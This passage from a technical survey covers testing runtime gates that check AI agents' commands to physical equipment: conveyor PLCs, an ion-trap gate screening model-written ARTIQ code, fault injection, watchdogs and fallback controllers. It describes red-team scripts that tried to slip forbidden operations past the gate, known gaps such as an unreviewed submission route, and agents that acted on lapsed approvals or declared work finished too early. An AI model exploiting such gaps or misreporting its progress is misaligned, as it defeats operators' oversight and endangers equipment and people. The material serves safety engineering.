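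The remedy is to count only changes that switch a condition between true and false. The gate then does not count a move from 180 to 181 but still detects a rise to 260 and a return to 180. In the replay, this version caused no refusals. It gives the database more work, because each update may require testing every stored condition that involves the updated quantity. An update took 2.3 ms with 10 stored conditions. With 10,000, it took 206 ms in the original database layout and 93 ms in an improved one. A change that waits 206 ms in the queue goes undetected for that long, so avoiding refusals this way can lengthen the unprotected interval.

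The same choice arises in the PLC. The team gave the emulated controller three variables besides the line state. When each changed 100 times a second and one counter covered everything, none of the valid commands ran. With a counter for the line state alone, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands. Both counters detected every pause that had been undone. A PLC programmer who reuses an existing "something changed" counter could therefore produce a line that never restarts, and that line would still pass a safety test that included no valid commands.

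### How often a plant changes in time

These tests don't measure how often a command becomes stale in a factory, because the script placed the pauses deliberately. To get an idea, D'Agati and colleagues checked the event log of a job shop, a workshop that makes varied orders on shared machines, for how often a machine that was idle at the time of a decision had started work before the command could arrive. If decisions fell at random moments of idle time, the machine had started work within a minute in 0.13% of cases and within an hour in 5.4%. If the planner decided as soon as a machine became idle, the figures were 14% and 43%.

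These figures come from one log with one-minute resolution, but they suggest that the timing of decisions matters about as much as the delay. An AI planner that responds to events will tend to decide just after something has changed, when further changes are likely. For example, a jam prompts the planner to propose a restart and also brings an operator to the machine.

The risk per command is small when the unprotected interval is short. If a relevant change occurs once a second and the interval between check and release lasts 1 to 2 ms, one or two commands in a thousand will be stale, but the consequences can be severe. D'Agati and colleagues recommend the mechanism for actions that could do serious harm or that wait a long time. For other actions, they doubt that a counter for the whole cell is worth the commands it would wrongly refuse.

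### Expiring approvals in other AI agents

Programmers call this kind of failure a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, and they have known it for decades from file systems. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, present what they describe as the first study of it in AI agents that use software tools. In their 66 tasks, a file or a server's answer could change after the agent had checked it. Combining three defences, one of which merges the check and the use into a single tool call, reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

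The test design closest to the scheduled pauses comes from research on web-browsing agents. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built web pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent is planning, each with a rule for judging whether the agent acted correctly. In one, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. A check just before the click shortened the unprotected interval from seconds to about a tenth of a second. The researchers could not eliminate this interval from outside the browser, for the same reason that a gate outside the PLC cannot eliminate it.

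An approval can also become invalid while the plant stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a software release whose approval is withdrawn after the agent has read the approval. The software and its destination have not changed, so a version check passes. On the conveyor, a shift supervisor might withdraw permission for a restart without touching the line. The PLC's counter would stay at 17, so the check would pass and the belt would start. The test series therefore needs trials in which only the permission changes.

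Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 repaired security faults in three agent products. In five of them, an old approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed and the approval had never covered the action the agent carried out, so a stale-command test would find none of them. In a separate study of five language models, three avoided nearly all unauthorized actions if they received timely notice that an approval had lapsed. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. A planner that responds well to notices therefore does not replace a check at the point of effect.

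Several designs handle human confirmation in a way that suits the conveyor. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval is added to the facts about the current situation, and the gate evaluates the whole request again before the action can start. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, apply a similar rule to business decisions such as insurance payments. If a relevant fact changes, the old approval lapses, and it does not revive when the fact returns to its earlier value. Applied to the undone pause, this strict rule would mean that the earlier approval stays lapsed. Their evidence is a scripted replay of 42 cases, in which the system identified 15 lapsed approvals. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect.

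Permissions can have version numbers, much like plant state. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, numbers each state of an agent's authority. A trading order is approved under number 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and the number rises to 42, so the final check before the order reaches the market rejects it. The tests went only as far as a simulated broker. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, observed an approved but delayed write replacing a newer version of a file in a running system for coding agents. In a controlled test, checking the file's version at the moment of writing blocked all 160 conflicting writes.

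*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for gateways between agents and software tools, includes an optional condition on the state of the data. D'Agati and colleagues point out that the gateway checks this condition itself, so it is another check on a copy. That may make little difference for a database, but a PLC's line state can change while the gateway's copy still has the old value.

#### Estimating how long an approval lasts

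Instead of checking again, a gate can estimate when an approval will expire. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, do this for systems in which a language model approves each adjustment. They measure how far a monitored quantity is from its limit and how fast it has been changing, and set the lifetime of the approval to

δ = min(δ_max, m / v),

where m is the distance to the limit, v a running average of the recent changes per step and δ_max a fixed maximum. Suppose the conveyor may restart only if there are at most 40 cartons on the table at its end. There are 34 now, and the number has been changing by about 2 per step. The approval then lasts three steps, and if the command needs eight steps to take effect, the gate uses a safe fallback instead.

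Shraga and colleagues tested the method in five simulators, none of which involved control hardware. Without the method, 3.4 to 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight steps later, compared with 0 to 1.8% with it. The approvals in this comparison came from a fixed rule rather than a language model, which isolates the effect of time but leaves the complete arrangement untested. In two of the simulators, the correct verdict changed almost as often after one step as after eight, so a faster gate would hardly have helped.

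The method suits quantities that move gradually toward a limit. An operator's pause gives no such warning, because the line state changes directly from running to paused. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can invalidate their estimate. The conveyor could use an estimated lifetime for the number of cartons and a version check in the PLC for the line state.

Checks made before a command takes effect also can't establish that the effect was the intended one. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the changes an agent made to a database with those that somebody approved. Where the database allows it, the system holds the changes back until it has compared them and discards them if they don't match. A motor's effect can't be held back this way, because the belt has to move before a sensor can measure its speed.

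## Testing a gate that screens control code written by a model

A restart command for the conveyor is a single request, which a gate can check against a few conditions. In a laboratory, an AI agent may instead write a whole program with thousands of timed laser pulses and voltage changes, which the gate must allow or block. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate, built at Duke University and the University of Maryland. It screens code for an ion trap, a vacuum chamber in which electric fields hold single charged atoms while lasers cool and control them.

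Both laboratories run their traps with ARTIQ, an open-source system of software and electronics that times signals to the nanosecond. The agent, based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its ARTIQ programs from scratch. Wang and colleagues designed the gate for an agent that makes mistakes or follows misleading text in a log file, and don't claim that the gate would withstand a determined attacker.

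### From script to token

Suppose the agent writes a script to measure how the ion responds to a laser pulse. The script sets the frequency and amplitude of the device that modulates the laser, opens a switch for 5 microseconds and counts the photons the ion emits. The agent submits the script as a tool call, a structured request to another program. The gate sits between the agent and the server that operates ARTIQ, so it receives the call before the server does.

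A syntax checker screens the script's text by comparing its imports and function calls with a list of forbidden ones, such as those that would let the script run other programs on the host computer.

If the script passes, the gate runs it in a simulator called dax.sim on a separate computer. Software models replace the devices, and the simulator lists every hardware operation the script would perform, with its values and timing. For the laser pulse, the list would show the modulator's frequency and amplitude and when the switch opens and closes. Because the list contains the final numbers, the gate can check an amplitude the script calculates in a loop as easily as one the agent typed in.

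The gate then compares each operation with the limits that the operators have set for that device. It blocks the call if any value is outside its limits. Otherwise it issues a token, an electronic permit to run that exact call once. If the agent changes even one number in the script, the token is no longer valid and the gate has to check the new version.

When the simulator is unreachable or gives no definite result, the gate blocks the call and refers it to a person. Sensitive operations, mainly those that could do irreversible damage, also need a token from an operator. The token may allow a set number of repeated runs, and the operator can revoke it. The automatic decision does not use a language model, so a tester can reproduce it exactly.

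To save time, the gate stores a fingerprint of each approved script and gives an identical resubmission a new token without simulating it again. The stored approval never expires. If an operator lowers an amplitude limit from 0.6 to 0.4, a script approved earlier with an amplitude of 0.5 can still run until the operator deletes the old approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accepted this because re-simulating every stored script after each change would slow routine tuning. A faster remedy might be to keep each script's list of operations and compare it with the new limits when the script is resubmitted. Testers can check for the problem by lowering a limit and resubmitting an approved script that now exceeds it.

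### Why the simulation follows one branch

The simulator models the electronics but not the ions. When a script reads a photon count, it always returns zero, as if the ion were dark. Suppose the script uses one amplitude for the next pulse if the count is above 20 and another otherwise. In the simulation the count is never above 20, so only the second amplitude appears in the list. On the real trap, a bright ion would lead to the first amplitude, which the gate has not checked.

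The automatic review therefore covers only scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on readings. The syntax checker rejects scripts when it detects such a dependence, but it can't detect every form. The agent's calibration scripts met the condition because they fixed all operations before reading any measurement. The agent adjusted its settings between runs, each time in a new script that went through the gate. The restriction rules out programs that correct a quantum state immediately after measuring it. On the conveyor, it would rule out a script that starts the belt and stops it when a carton reaches the light sensor.

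The simulator, which Riesebos and Brown developed in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (2022), lets testers set the simulated inputs, so it can also return other readings. A second run with a bright ion would reveal the other amplitude. But each independent yes-or-no decision doubles the number of paths. Ten decisions give 1,024 paths. With 40 decisions, a simulator that needed one millisecond per path would take about 35 years to run them all. If a loop repeats until a reading changes, the number of paths may not be fixed. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

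A limit in the electronics applies whichever branch of the code produced a value, because the electronics check the value when it arrives. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They treat an agent as a fallible operator and recommend setting limits on travel, speed and exposure in the device firmware or the control system wherever possible. Checking the simulated list is still useful with these limits in place, because it can stop a bad script before the first pulse.

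### Limits and device models

A gate that compares commands with their limits correctly can still release a dangerous command if a limit is wrong. Suppose two channels feed the same laser beam, each with a limit of 60 milliwatts, and the optics can take 100. With both channels at 60, the beam carries 120 milliwatts, although each value is allowed. The gate can enforce a combined limit only if an operator has written one. It also checks only the outputs that the current script commands. If a device still holds a setting from earlier, the safety of that setting depends on the review of the script that made it or on the operator who did.

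Wang and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how the gate treats commands to undeclared devices, meaning those without configured limits. They write in their description of the design that the gate blocks such a command and refers it to a person, but in their table of the gate's boundaries they list it as passing. Anyone who installs the gate should check which is correct by sending a harmless command to an undeclared channel with nothing connected to it.

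The limits can also come with the equipment. BitMat's *QuEra automatizza con Anthropic un sistema laser per computer quantistici*, a company account in the Italian trade press, reports that devices under the Model Hardware Standard declare their own operating limits, interlocks and emergency stops. A manufacturer knows what would damage its laser driver, but probably not how much light a particular laboratory's optics can take.

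The gate also depends on the device models. Riesebos and Brown replaced each driver, the software that turns a command such as "switch off" into electrical events, with a simplified version. They ran 14 common experiments from one ion trap and seven from another, on a real controller and in simulation. With the better simulator setting for each type of experiment, the simulated duration differed from the real one by an average of 2.1%, which they report as 97.9% accuracy. The comparison covers only timing, so it does not establish that a simulated amplitude or voltage matches the real output.

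When the simplified drivers got the timing wrong, they nearly always inserted too little delay. If the missing delay falls between switching an output on and off, the real pulse lasts longer than the simulated one. The simulator also can't reliably predict missed deadlines. ARTIQ gives each operation a time stamp, and the controller raises an error if that time has already passed. A script that stops at such an error could leave a laser on, even though the simulated list shows it switching off a moment later.

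Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator does not reproduce every advanced driver function, so the list can differ from what the hardware does. Engineers can check for differences by disconnecting the laser or high-voltage supply, running approved scripts, and measuring the outputs with an oscilloscope. They should compare every driver function that the gate may approve, because a match on one function is little evidence that another will match.

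### Calibrating a real ion trap at Duke

At Duke, the agent's scripts controlled real lasers and electronics acting on two real ions, a calcium ion and a molecule that shared its motion. Operators gave the agent a short request for each of five stages, and facts such as the beam's alignment and the magnetic field strength. The agent wrote the code, read the results and revised its scripts.

| Stage | Purpose | Result | Operator advice |
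|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with a laser | Good enough for the later stages | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the laser frequency that excites the calcium ion | Frequency found and reused in later stages | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining motion | On average 0.20 ± 0.06 and 0.45 ± 0.09 quanta in the two kinds of motion | Take more data, scan and fit the signals, use a stricter fit criterion, shorten the sequence |
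| Rabi measurement | Find the pulse length that flips the ion's state | 4.97 microseconds, with a contrast of 0.975 | None |
| Ramsey measurement | Find how long the ion keeps its quantum phase | 904 ± 32 microseconds | None |

After the advice on sideband cooling, the agent changed its method and cut the sequence from about 80 to 19 milliseconds, leaving the ions with comparable remaining motion. These are physical results, since a script can run without errors and still fail to cool the ions. Wang and colleagues still plan to compare the results directly with the laboratory's hand-written calibration.

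A harder task was to cancel the magnetic field from the 60 Hz power line, which disturbs the calcium ion. The agent measured the disturbance with the ion and programmed a separate waveform generator, which drove a compensating coil. The signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds without compensation, whereas the ion kept its phase for 1,483 ± 73 microseconds with it. The team then left the compensation off and started every measurement at the same point of the power-line cycle, which gave 1,497 ± 79 microseconds. The agreement between these two results is good evidence that the waveform cancelled the field.

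However, the waveform generator was outside the simulator, so its commands needed tokens from an operator. The result shows that an agent can work across several instruments under human authorization, but it doesn't test automatic screening of waveforms.

Operators also had to advise the agent repeatedly during this task. It kept tuning the overall strength and delay of the waveform after this had stopped helping, and it declared the work finished too early. The coil and amplifier shifted each frequency in the waveform differently, so each frequency needed its own correction. When the team later asked the same model about such issues one at a time in a fresh session, it answered correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had the knowledge but failed to recognize when to change its approach. They base this on a single campaign, and a well-posed question already identifies the issue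 that matters.

An experiment at MIT gives some idea of how often a model notices such an issue unprompted. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026) had an agent measure atomic defects in real diamond. In one run, the agent needed human advice to see that a calibration error had shifted its results. The team later gave three models the project files from before the advice, without mentioning the error. The best combination of model and reasoning setting identified the error in 55 of 100 runs, and the worst in 7.

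Such errors can pass a gate that checks hardware limits, because a badly calibrated pulse can be safe for the equipment. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a similar case with a laboratory robot that handles liquids. GPT-4 wrote a script that ran without errors in the manufacturer's simulator but left out the operations it was supposed to perform.

The Duke calibrations show that the gate let useful work through. They are weaker evidence that it prevented damage, because an agent that never proposed a dangerous value would have produced the same results without a gate. Knowing how often the gate intervened would help. In a simulated drone test that the same survey describes, none of 110 trials designed to break a flight boundary succeeded. The model declined 48 of the commands and the server blocked the other 62, so the gate alone did not account for the result.

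### Live electronics without ions at Maryland

At Maryland, Wang and colleagues connected the agent and the gate to the control system of a separate ytterbium ion trap. The agent ran sweeps over representative radio-frequency and digital control channels, and the gate checked the values against the limits. The electronics were live, but the team used no signal from trapped ions, so this was a hardware test without plant feedback.

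Such a test can reveal a wrong device name, a missing driver or a limit in the wrong unit. This test also showed that the software could move to a second laboratory with different devices, if that laboratory uses ARTIQ. It could not show whether any of the commands would have cooled or measured an ion. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by the Maryland laboratory, describes both sites as live trapped-ion experiments. The agent calibrated a trap only at the other site, but a reader of the summary could easily assume that it did so at Maryland too.

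### 1,932 test scripts

The team then tried to get forbidden operations past the Maryland gate. A language model or a person wrote each of 1,932 scripts and predicted the gate's response, and the team compared that prediction with its actual response. The set included 631 realistic calibration scripts that the gate should approve. About 250 further tests checked internal functions, such as token handling.

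The gate rejected every script that openly commanded a value beyond a configured limit, including when the value was inside a recorded pulse sequence or built up over the repetitions of a loop. The testers could not reuse a token, transfer it to another tool or use it for two calls at once. A stored approval did not apply to a modified script.

The gate approved all 631 legitimate scripts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its deterministic design. But a deterministic gate can still consistently refuse a valid script, for example if an operator sets a limit too low. The result therefore applies only to the kinds of script and the limits tested, and even there, 631 approvals don't rule out a small rate of false refusals. The gate's design also rules out code that reacts to measurements, however useful that code is.

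QLab reports that the gate correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. This is true only under the study's own classification, which puts the remaining approvals in a separate group at the boundary of the gate's protection. Some involve matters that the designers leave to the operators, such as undeclared devices and missing limits. Others expose gaps that Wang and colleagues consider open. A buyer should ask for the results from both groups, since a dangerous command does the same damage in either group.

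Three gaps remain. The syntax checker catches recognizable misuse but cannot catch every way of writing a forbidden operation in a general-purpose language. The simulator's device models are incomplete. A submitted file can also run without review through a separate route, which the team has left open for efficiency and plans to close. This route limits the claim that every call goes through the gate, an assumption Qin and colleagues also had to make for their robot gate.

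For the syntax checker, Wang and colleagues propose replacing the list of forbidden constructions with a list of permitted ones. In their data, this would block every evasion that the old checker approved and still allow every legitimate script, because each of those evasions used some form of code that the legitimate scripts did not contain. The new checker would also refuse any unfamiliar code, including some that is valid. The old checker refused no legitimate scripts in testing, but the team would have to measure false refusals again for the new one, preferably with legitimate scripts that were not used to draw up the list.

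### Equipment the agent cannot use

Wang and colleagues withheld two especially hazardous devices from the agent. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where the oxygen reacts with a calcium ion in the first step of making the molecule. The valve and its high-voltage line appear in the simulator's list, and the gate rejects any script that operates them. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply outside ARTIQ, so it is not in the list and the agent has no connection to it.

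A team can exclude an action instead of validating it, because exclusion leaves a much simpler claim to test. To let the agent operate the oxygen valve, the team would probably need limits on each opening and on the total amount of gas, a model of the chamber pressure, and trials with real gas to check that model. The simulator includes none of these. If the agent may never operate the valve, the team only has to show that none of the agent's commands can reach the valve. They can test this with the valve disconnected and a voltage probe on its supply line.

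The oven is better protected than the valve because the agent could not reach it even if the gate failed completely. Blocking the valve depends on the gate and on the simulator listing the command correctly, so an incomplete device model or a route around the gate could let the command through. A manual switch in the valve's supply line would protect the valve in the same way as the oven, as long as the agent cannot operate the switch.

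People still have to do the excluded work. Operators reload the trap when it loses its ions, which limits how long the agent can work alone. Switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the ions, also needs an operator's approval.

Facilities divide this work differently. The agent in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) writes code for a particle accelerator, and an operator has to approve every write to the control system. Operator approval covers equipment that no simulator models, but the operator has to understand the code and may read it less carefully after many approvals. In the MIT experiment, the agent can only request measurements, and fixed software checks the requests and controls the instruments.

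Du and colleagues recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway makes only named channels visible and lets the agent write only to those its task requires. Changes to the agent's code can't remove this restriction.

On the conveyor line, the PLC could accept restart requests from the agent but no changes to the maximum speed or the guard-door interlock. Testers would attempt those changes from the agent's account and then from every other computer it can reach. They would have to repeat the test after each network change, because a technician who connects a cable for remote maintenance may also give the agent a route to the drive settings.

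## Injecting faults and testing the stop

A gate that blocks every bad command on a working conveyor may behave differently when a sensor sticks or the gate's computer crashes. In fault injection, engineers cause such failures deliberately and record what the machine does. They should write down the expected response first, because afterwards they can easily justify whatever the machine did.

### A fault list for the conveyor

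| Fault | What to inject | Expected response | What to measure | Where to create it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Hold the jam sensor at "clear" while a carton blocks it | A second sensor or a plausibility check blocks the restart | Time to detection, cartons that collide | Bench, because real cartons would pile up |
| Biased sensor | Add a constant error to the belt-speed signal, then a slowly growing one | The PLC notices that speed and motor current disagree | Smallest error detected, true speed reached | Bench, because the real belt could overspeed |
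| Delayed sensor | Hold readings back by 50, 200 and 1,000 ms, with old and then with new timestamps | The gate refuses a restart based on old readings | True age of the reading at release | Bench |
| Lost link | Unplug the cable between gate and PLC before, during and after a command | The belt stops within the set time, and no old command runs after reconnection | Time from unplugging to motor off, late commands | Bench, then the plant with an empty belt |
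| Crashed gate | End the gate's program between approval and release, then restart it | No start gets through, but a stop does | Commands lost, repeated or late | Bench, then the plant with an empty belt |
| Stalled model | Freeze the planner's program without ending it | A fallback takes over or the belt stops | Time to takeover | Bench first |
| Power dip | Cut the PLC's supply for 5, 50 and 500 ms | The PLC keeps running, or restarts with the motor output off | Output voltage throughout, state after the restart | Bench, because a dip can damage other equipment |
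| Jammed actuator | Let the simulated motor draw current without turning | The drive cuts the current, and nothing reports a successful restart | Time to cut-off, reported state | Bench, because a real jam can burn out the motor |
| Weak actuator | Reduce the simulated brake's torque by half | The PLC notices the longer stop and lowers the permitted speed | Stopping distance, time to detection | Bench, because a real belt would run on |

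In each trial, the conveyor first runs normally. The script then injects the fault, keeps it active until the response is complete, and removes it. Recording should continue after that, since a command delayed by a lost link may arrive when the link returns. A gate that crashes while idle is an easy case, so the script should vary the crash time across trials, in small steps through the milliseconds between approval and release. The series also needs trials without a fault, to show how often the protection stops the conveyor when nothing is wrong.

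Where the fault is injected determines how much of the system the test covers. If the script overwrites the jam sensor's value in the gate's memory, it tests only the code that uses this value. Opening the sensor's wire with a relay also tests the PLC's input board and shows whether the program can tell a broken wire from a clear beam.

Slow faults are harder to detect than sudden ones. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with a statistical monitor that checks for unusual combinations of readings. The monitor confirmed a sudden pressure-sensor error within 1 minute and a pump failure within 2, but needed 8.5 minutes for a vent valve that lost its capacity gradually. Testing only sudden faults would make this monitor look faster than it is.

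A simulated jam shows how the controls react, but the simulated motor temperature is only as accurate as the model. Unplugging a cable or ending a program on the real line causes little disruption if the belt is empty, and it can show whether the plant's network switches recover differently from those on the bench.

### Refusing a start and refusing a stop

A gate fails closed when it rejects any command it cannot finish checking. This is a sensible default for a restart, because the belt stays still and the plant loses some production. But the same rule keeps the belt running when the command is a stop. Suppose the planner detects a carton being crushed and requests a stop just as the database that holds the line state goes down. A gate that treats all commands alike will reject the stop because it cannot check it.

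The Messina study of stale commands, *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore treats stops separately. The operator's policy assigns each type of action to a class, such as start, motion or stop. The gate checks a stop only for correct format, so it does not refuse one because the request is old or the plant state is unavailable. A stop also does not wait for other commands to the same machine. The planner cannot choose the class, so it cannot avoid the other checks by labeling another action a stop. But if the operator forgets to classify a stop, the gate checks it like a start, and if the operator classifies a restart as a stop, the gate checks only its format. To find these errors, testers should send every action name on the list while the database is down.

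A restart that the planner requested earlier may still be waiting in the gate when the stop goes out. If the gate then releases the restart, the belt stops and starts again. To prevent this, the gate records the time of each stop and rejects every other command for that machine that the planner decided on before that time.

D'Agati and colleagues tested this rule by holding a restart at its last check for 40 ms and sending a stop 0 to 60 ms after the restart. They ran 330 trials in each of two release modes, one with the last check in the gate and one with the atomic commit in the database. Without the rule, 238 restarts went out after the stop in the first mode and 245 in the second. With it, none did in either mode, and the gate still released all valid restarts in the control trials. The tests ran entirely in software on one server, so no physical equipment moved.

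As with the scheduled pauses, the figures of 238 and 245 depend on the chosen timing. The rule cannot cancel a restart that the gate has already sent, and it covers only one machine and one running copy of the gate.

The gate also relies on synchronized clocks. If the planner's clock runs 50 ms ahead, a restart decided 30 ms before the stop appears to come 20 ms after it, and the gate lets it through. A test on one server would miss this error because the clocks agree automatically. A bench test should therefore repeat the trials with the planner on another computer and its clock deliberately set wrong.

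Stopping everything can be unsafe. In the *OperAItor* plant, the reaction absorbs heat and the incoming feed helps keep the reactor cool. When the pressure reaches 4.0 bar, the protective system turns off the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running. It restricts the feed only at 4.35 bar. Before testing a stop, engineers have to specify which outputs should switch off, in what order, and which should stay on.

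### Crashes and bad networks

In the system D'Agati and colleagues tested, one program commits each approved command to a log, and another reads the log and passes the commands to the actuator. The researchers also deliberately crashed both programs and the database, partly in emulation and partly for real. No command disappeared or took effect twice.

The actuators in these tests were stubs, small programs that stand in for the real device, and D'Agati and colleagues caution that the result does not prove each command has exactly one physical effect. Their design assumes the actuator saves a note such as "command 83 done" in the same step as the effect, which a stub can do but a motor cannot. If the program crashes after the belt has moved but before saving the note, it restarts with command 83 still open and sends the command again. Repeating "run" does no harm to a running belt, but repeating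 "advance by one carton" moves the belt twice as far as intended. Engineers can test this on a bench by crashing the program at many points around the motor's start and counting the pulses from the belt's encoder.

A log that preserves commands through a crash can preserve a command that is no longer safe. Suppose the program that reads the log is down for a minute while an operator pauses the line. When the program returns, it finds the old restart command. The Messina software can recheck the plant state and deadline at this point, but the option is off by default. A tester can check for this fault by crashing the program with a restart command in the log, pausing the line, bringing the program back and seeing whether the belt moves.

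In the network tests, the gate released no command whose conditions had changed. Its age limit also made it refuse valid commands that were delayed. This limit must not apply to stop commands, because they would then fail when the network was overloaded.

### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop or hands control to another program unless a regular heartbeat keeps resetting it.

Suppose the gate sends the PLC a heartbeat every 20 ms, and the PLC stops the belt if none arrives for 100 ms. The timer expires 100 ms after a crash if the gate fails just after a heartbeat, and 80 ms after if it fails just before the next one. The PLC may then need another 10 ms scan to act, so the motor output switches off 80 to 110 ms after the crash. At 0.5 m/s the belt travels 4 to 5.5 cm before the output switches off, then coasts to a stop. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes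 more false stops when the network is busy.

Ending a program is too easy a test of a watchdog, because the heartbeat stops too. Many programs send heartbeats from a separate thread, which may keep running while the model's calculation hangs, so testers should also freeze the calculation while leaving the rest of the program running. Including the number of the latest completed calculation in each heartbeat would reveal such a hang.

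A heartbeat also can't show that the program's output makes sense. *PhyAgentOS* gives the example of a robot gripper that closes on empty air while every layer of software reports success. All heartbeats would continue, and only a sensor that detects whether the object is there would reveal the failure.

### Handing control to a fallback

Refusing commands is enough for a stationary belt, but a moving robot or a balancing machine still needs control after the refusal, so many designs include a second controller. The Simplex architecture, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable one and a monitor that switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe state. A second copy of the same neural network would be a poor fallback because it would probably make the same mistake. A gate is usually closer to shielding,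 which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes from this switching. In shielding, a check rejects or alters single actions while the learned controller continues to run the system.

The fallback has to take over while it can still bring the machine back to normal. The states from which it can do so form its region of attraction. For a vehicle approaching a wall, these are roughly the states in which the remaining distance exceeds the braking distance.

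A delay in the switch shrinks the usable part of this region. Take a simplified balancing machine whose tilt x follows

dx/dt = a·x + u,

where a describes how quickly the machine tips over and the motor can push with at most U in either direction. The fallback can recover while x is below x_max = U/a, because up to that point the motor is stronger than the tipping. In the worst case the faulty controller pushes the wrong way with full force until the switch is complete, T seconds after the monitor's threshold is crossed. For the tilt to be still below x_max at that moment, the monitor has to react at

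x_switch < x_max · (2e^(−aT) − 1).

With a = 5 per second and a recoverable tilt of 10 degrees, the threshold must be below 9.2 degrees for a delay of 8 ms and below 5.6 degrees for a delay of 50 ms. At 139 ms the threshold falls to zero, so no monitor that acts only after the machine tilts can guarantee recovery.

#### A neural network on a real pendulum

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built such a switch for a rotary inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging the arm below it (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). The pole, motor, sensors and computer were real. A neural network with 769 parameters balanced the pole under Linux. A real-time operating system, in an isolated partition on the same chip, ran the monitor and a conventional fallback controller.

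Every 2 ms, the monitor computes an index from the angles and their speeds. The index is 0 when the pole is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The fallback takes over when the index exceeds 1, and the network regains control only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. The monitor also acts as a watchdog by checking that fresh commands keep arriving from the network.

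In the recorded example, someone gave the pole a strong push and the neural network steered it toward a fall. The monitor switched control to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed. Nesti and colleagues report no success rate, so the example shows that the switch can work on real hardware, but not how reliably.

Over 10,000 samples, the reported time for the path from the measurement through the network and back ranged from 289 to 3,976 microseconds. The control cycle lasts 4,000 microseconds, so the slowest sample left a margin of only 24. If the samples came from consecutive cycles, they cover only 40 seconds of operation, and later deadline misses, which the freshness check is meant to catch, would not be surprising.

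The monitor checks only the pole's current state, so a bad enough command could move the pole out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they never saw the problem in their experiments. To check the estimate, they simulated starting states along the region's estimated boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered from all of them, but they note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

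#### Predicting before switching

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that has to stay within 1 m of a path. Before the robot carries out a command from the learned controller, a decision module predicts the state the command would put it in. The module allows the command only if at least one of several verified fallbacks could recover from that state.

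The researchers compute the recoverable states in advance. They divide the possible positions and headings into small cells and, for each cell, calculate a tube that contains every path the robot could take under the fallback. A cell is safe if its tube stays within the 1 m limit and ends in a central region where the errors are certain to shrink. They repeat the calculation for different curvatures because a robot that is too far left recovers more easily in some bends than in others. While driving, the robot uses only the states that are safe for every curvature it may meet during the recovery.

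In a simulation with the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough. The team used a second simulation, with dynamics that the equations leave out, to find how far ahead the module has to predict. Trials on the physical robot showed that this value was about right, and the switch also protected the robot from a controller trained to imitate recorded driving. A decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case still used less than 10% of the control period, but it was almost 150 times the average, so the average alone would be a poor basis for choosing T in the formula above. The guarantee holds only for the range of conditions in the calculation. A much heavier payload, for example, would need a new calculation.

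#### Testing the switch

Engineers should first test the fallback alone. On a bench, they can start the simulated machine in any state, including states from which it will fall. They should test many starting states near the calculated boundary of recoverable states, and vary the load, friction and battery voltage. It is dangerous if the monitor classifies a state as recoverable but the fallback fails from it, while the opposite error only causes unnecessary switching.

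Next, a script replaces the learned controller and sends the most harmful command it can. Testers record the delay from when the state crosses the threshold to when the fallback's first command reaches the actuator. In the pendulum, if the state crosses the threshold just after a check, up to 2 ms can pass before the next check and then up to 4 ms before the next motor command, plus computing time. Testers should start the trials at different points in these cycles and compare the longest delay with the formula.

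The return to the learned controller should be tested separately. In the pendulum, the network regains control whenever the index falls below 0.1, even if it is still faulty, so it could destabilize the pole repeatedly. A short push would not reveal this, so the fault should stay active for several switches. Testers should also check for a jump in the motor command at each handover, which could happen if, for instance, the fallback's stored record of past errors is out of date.

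### Interlocks that read the true state

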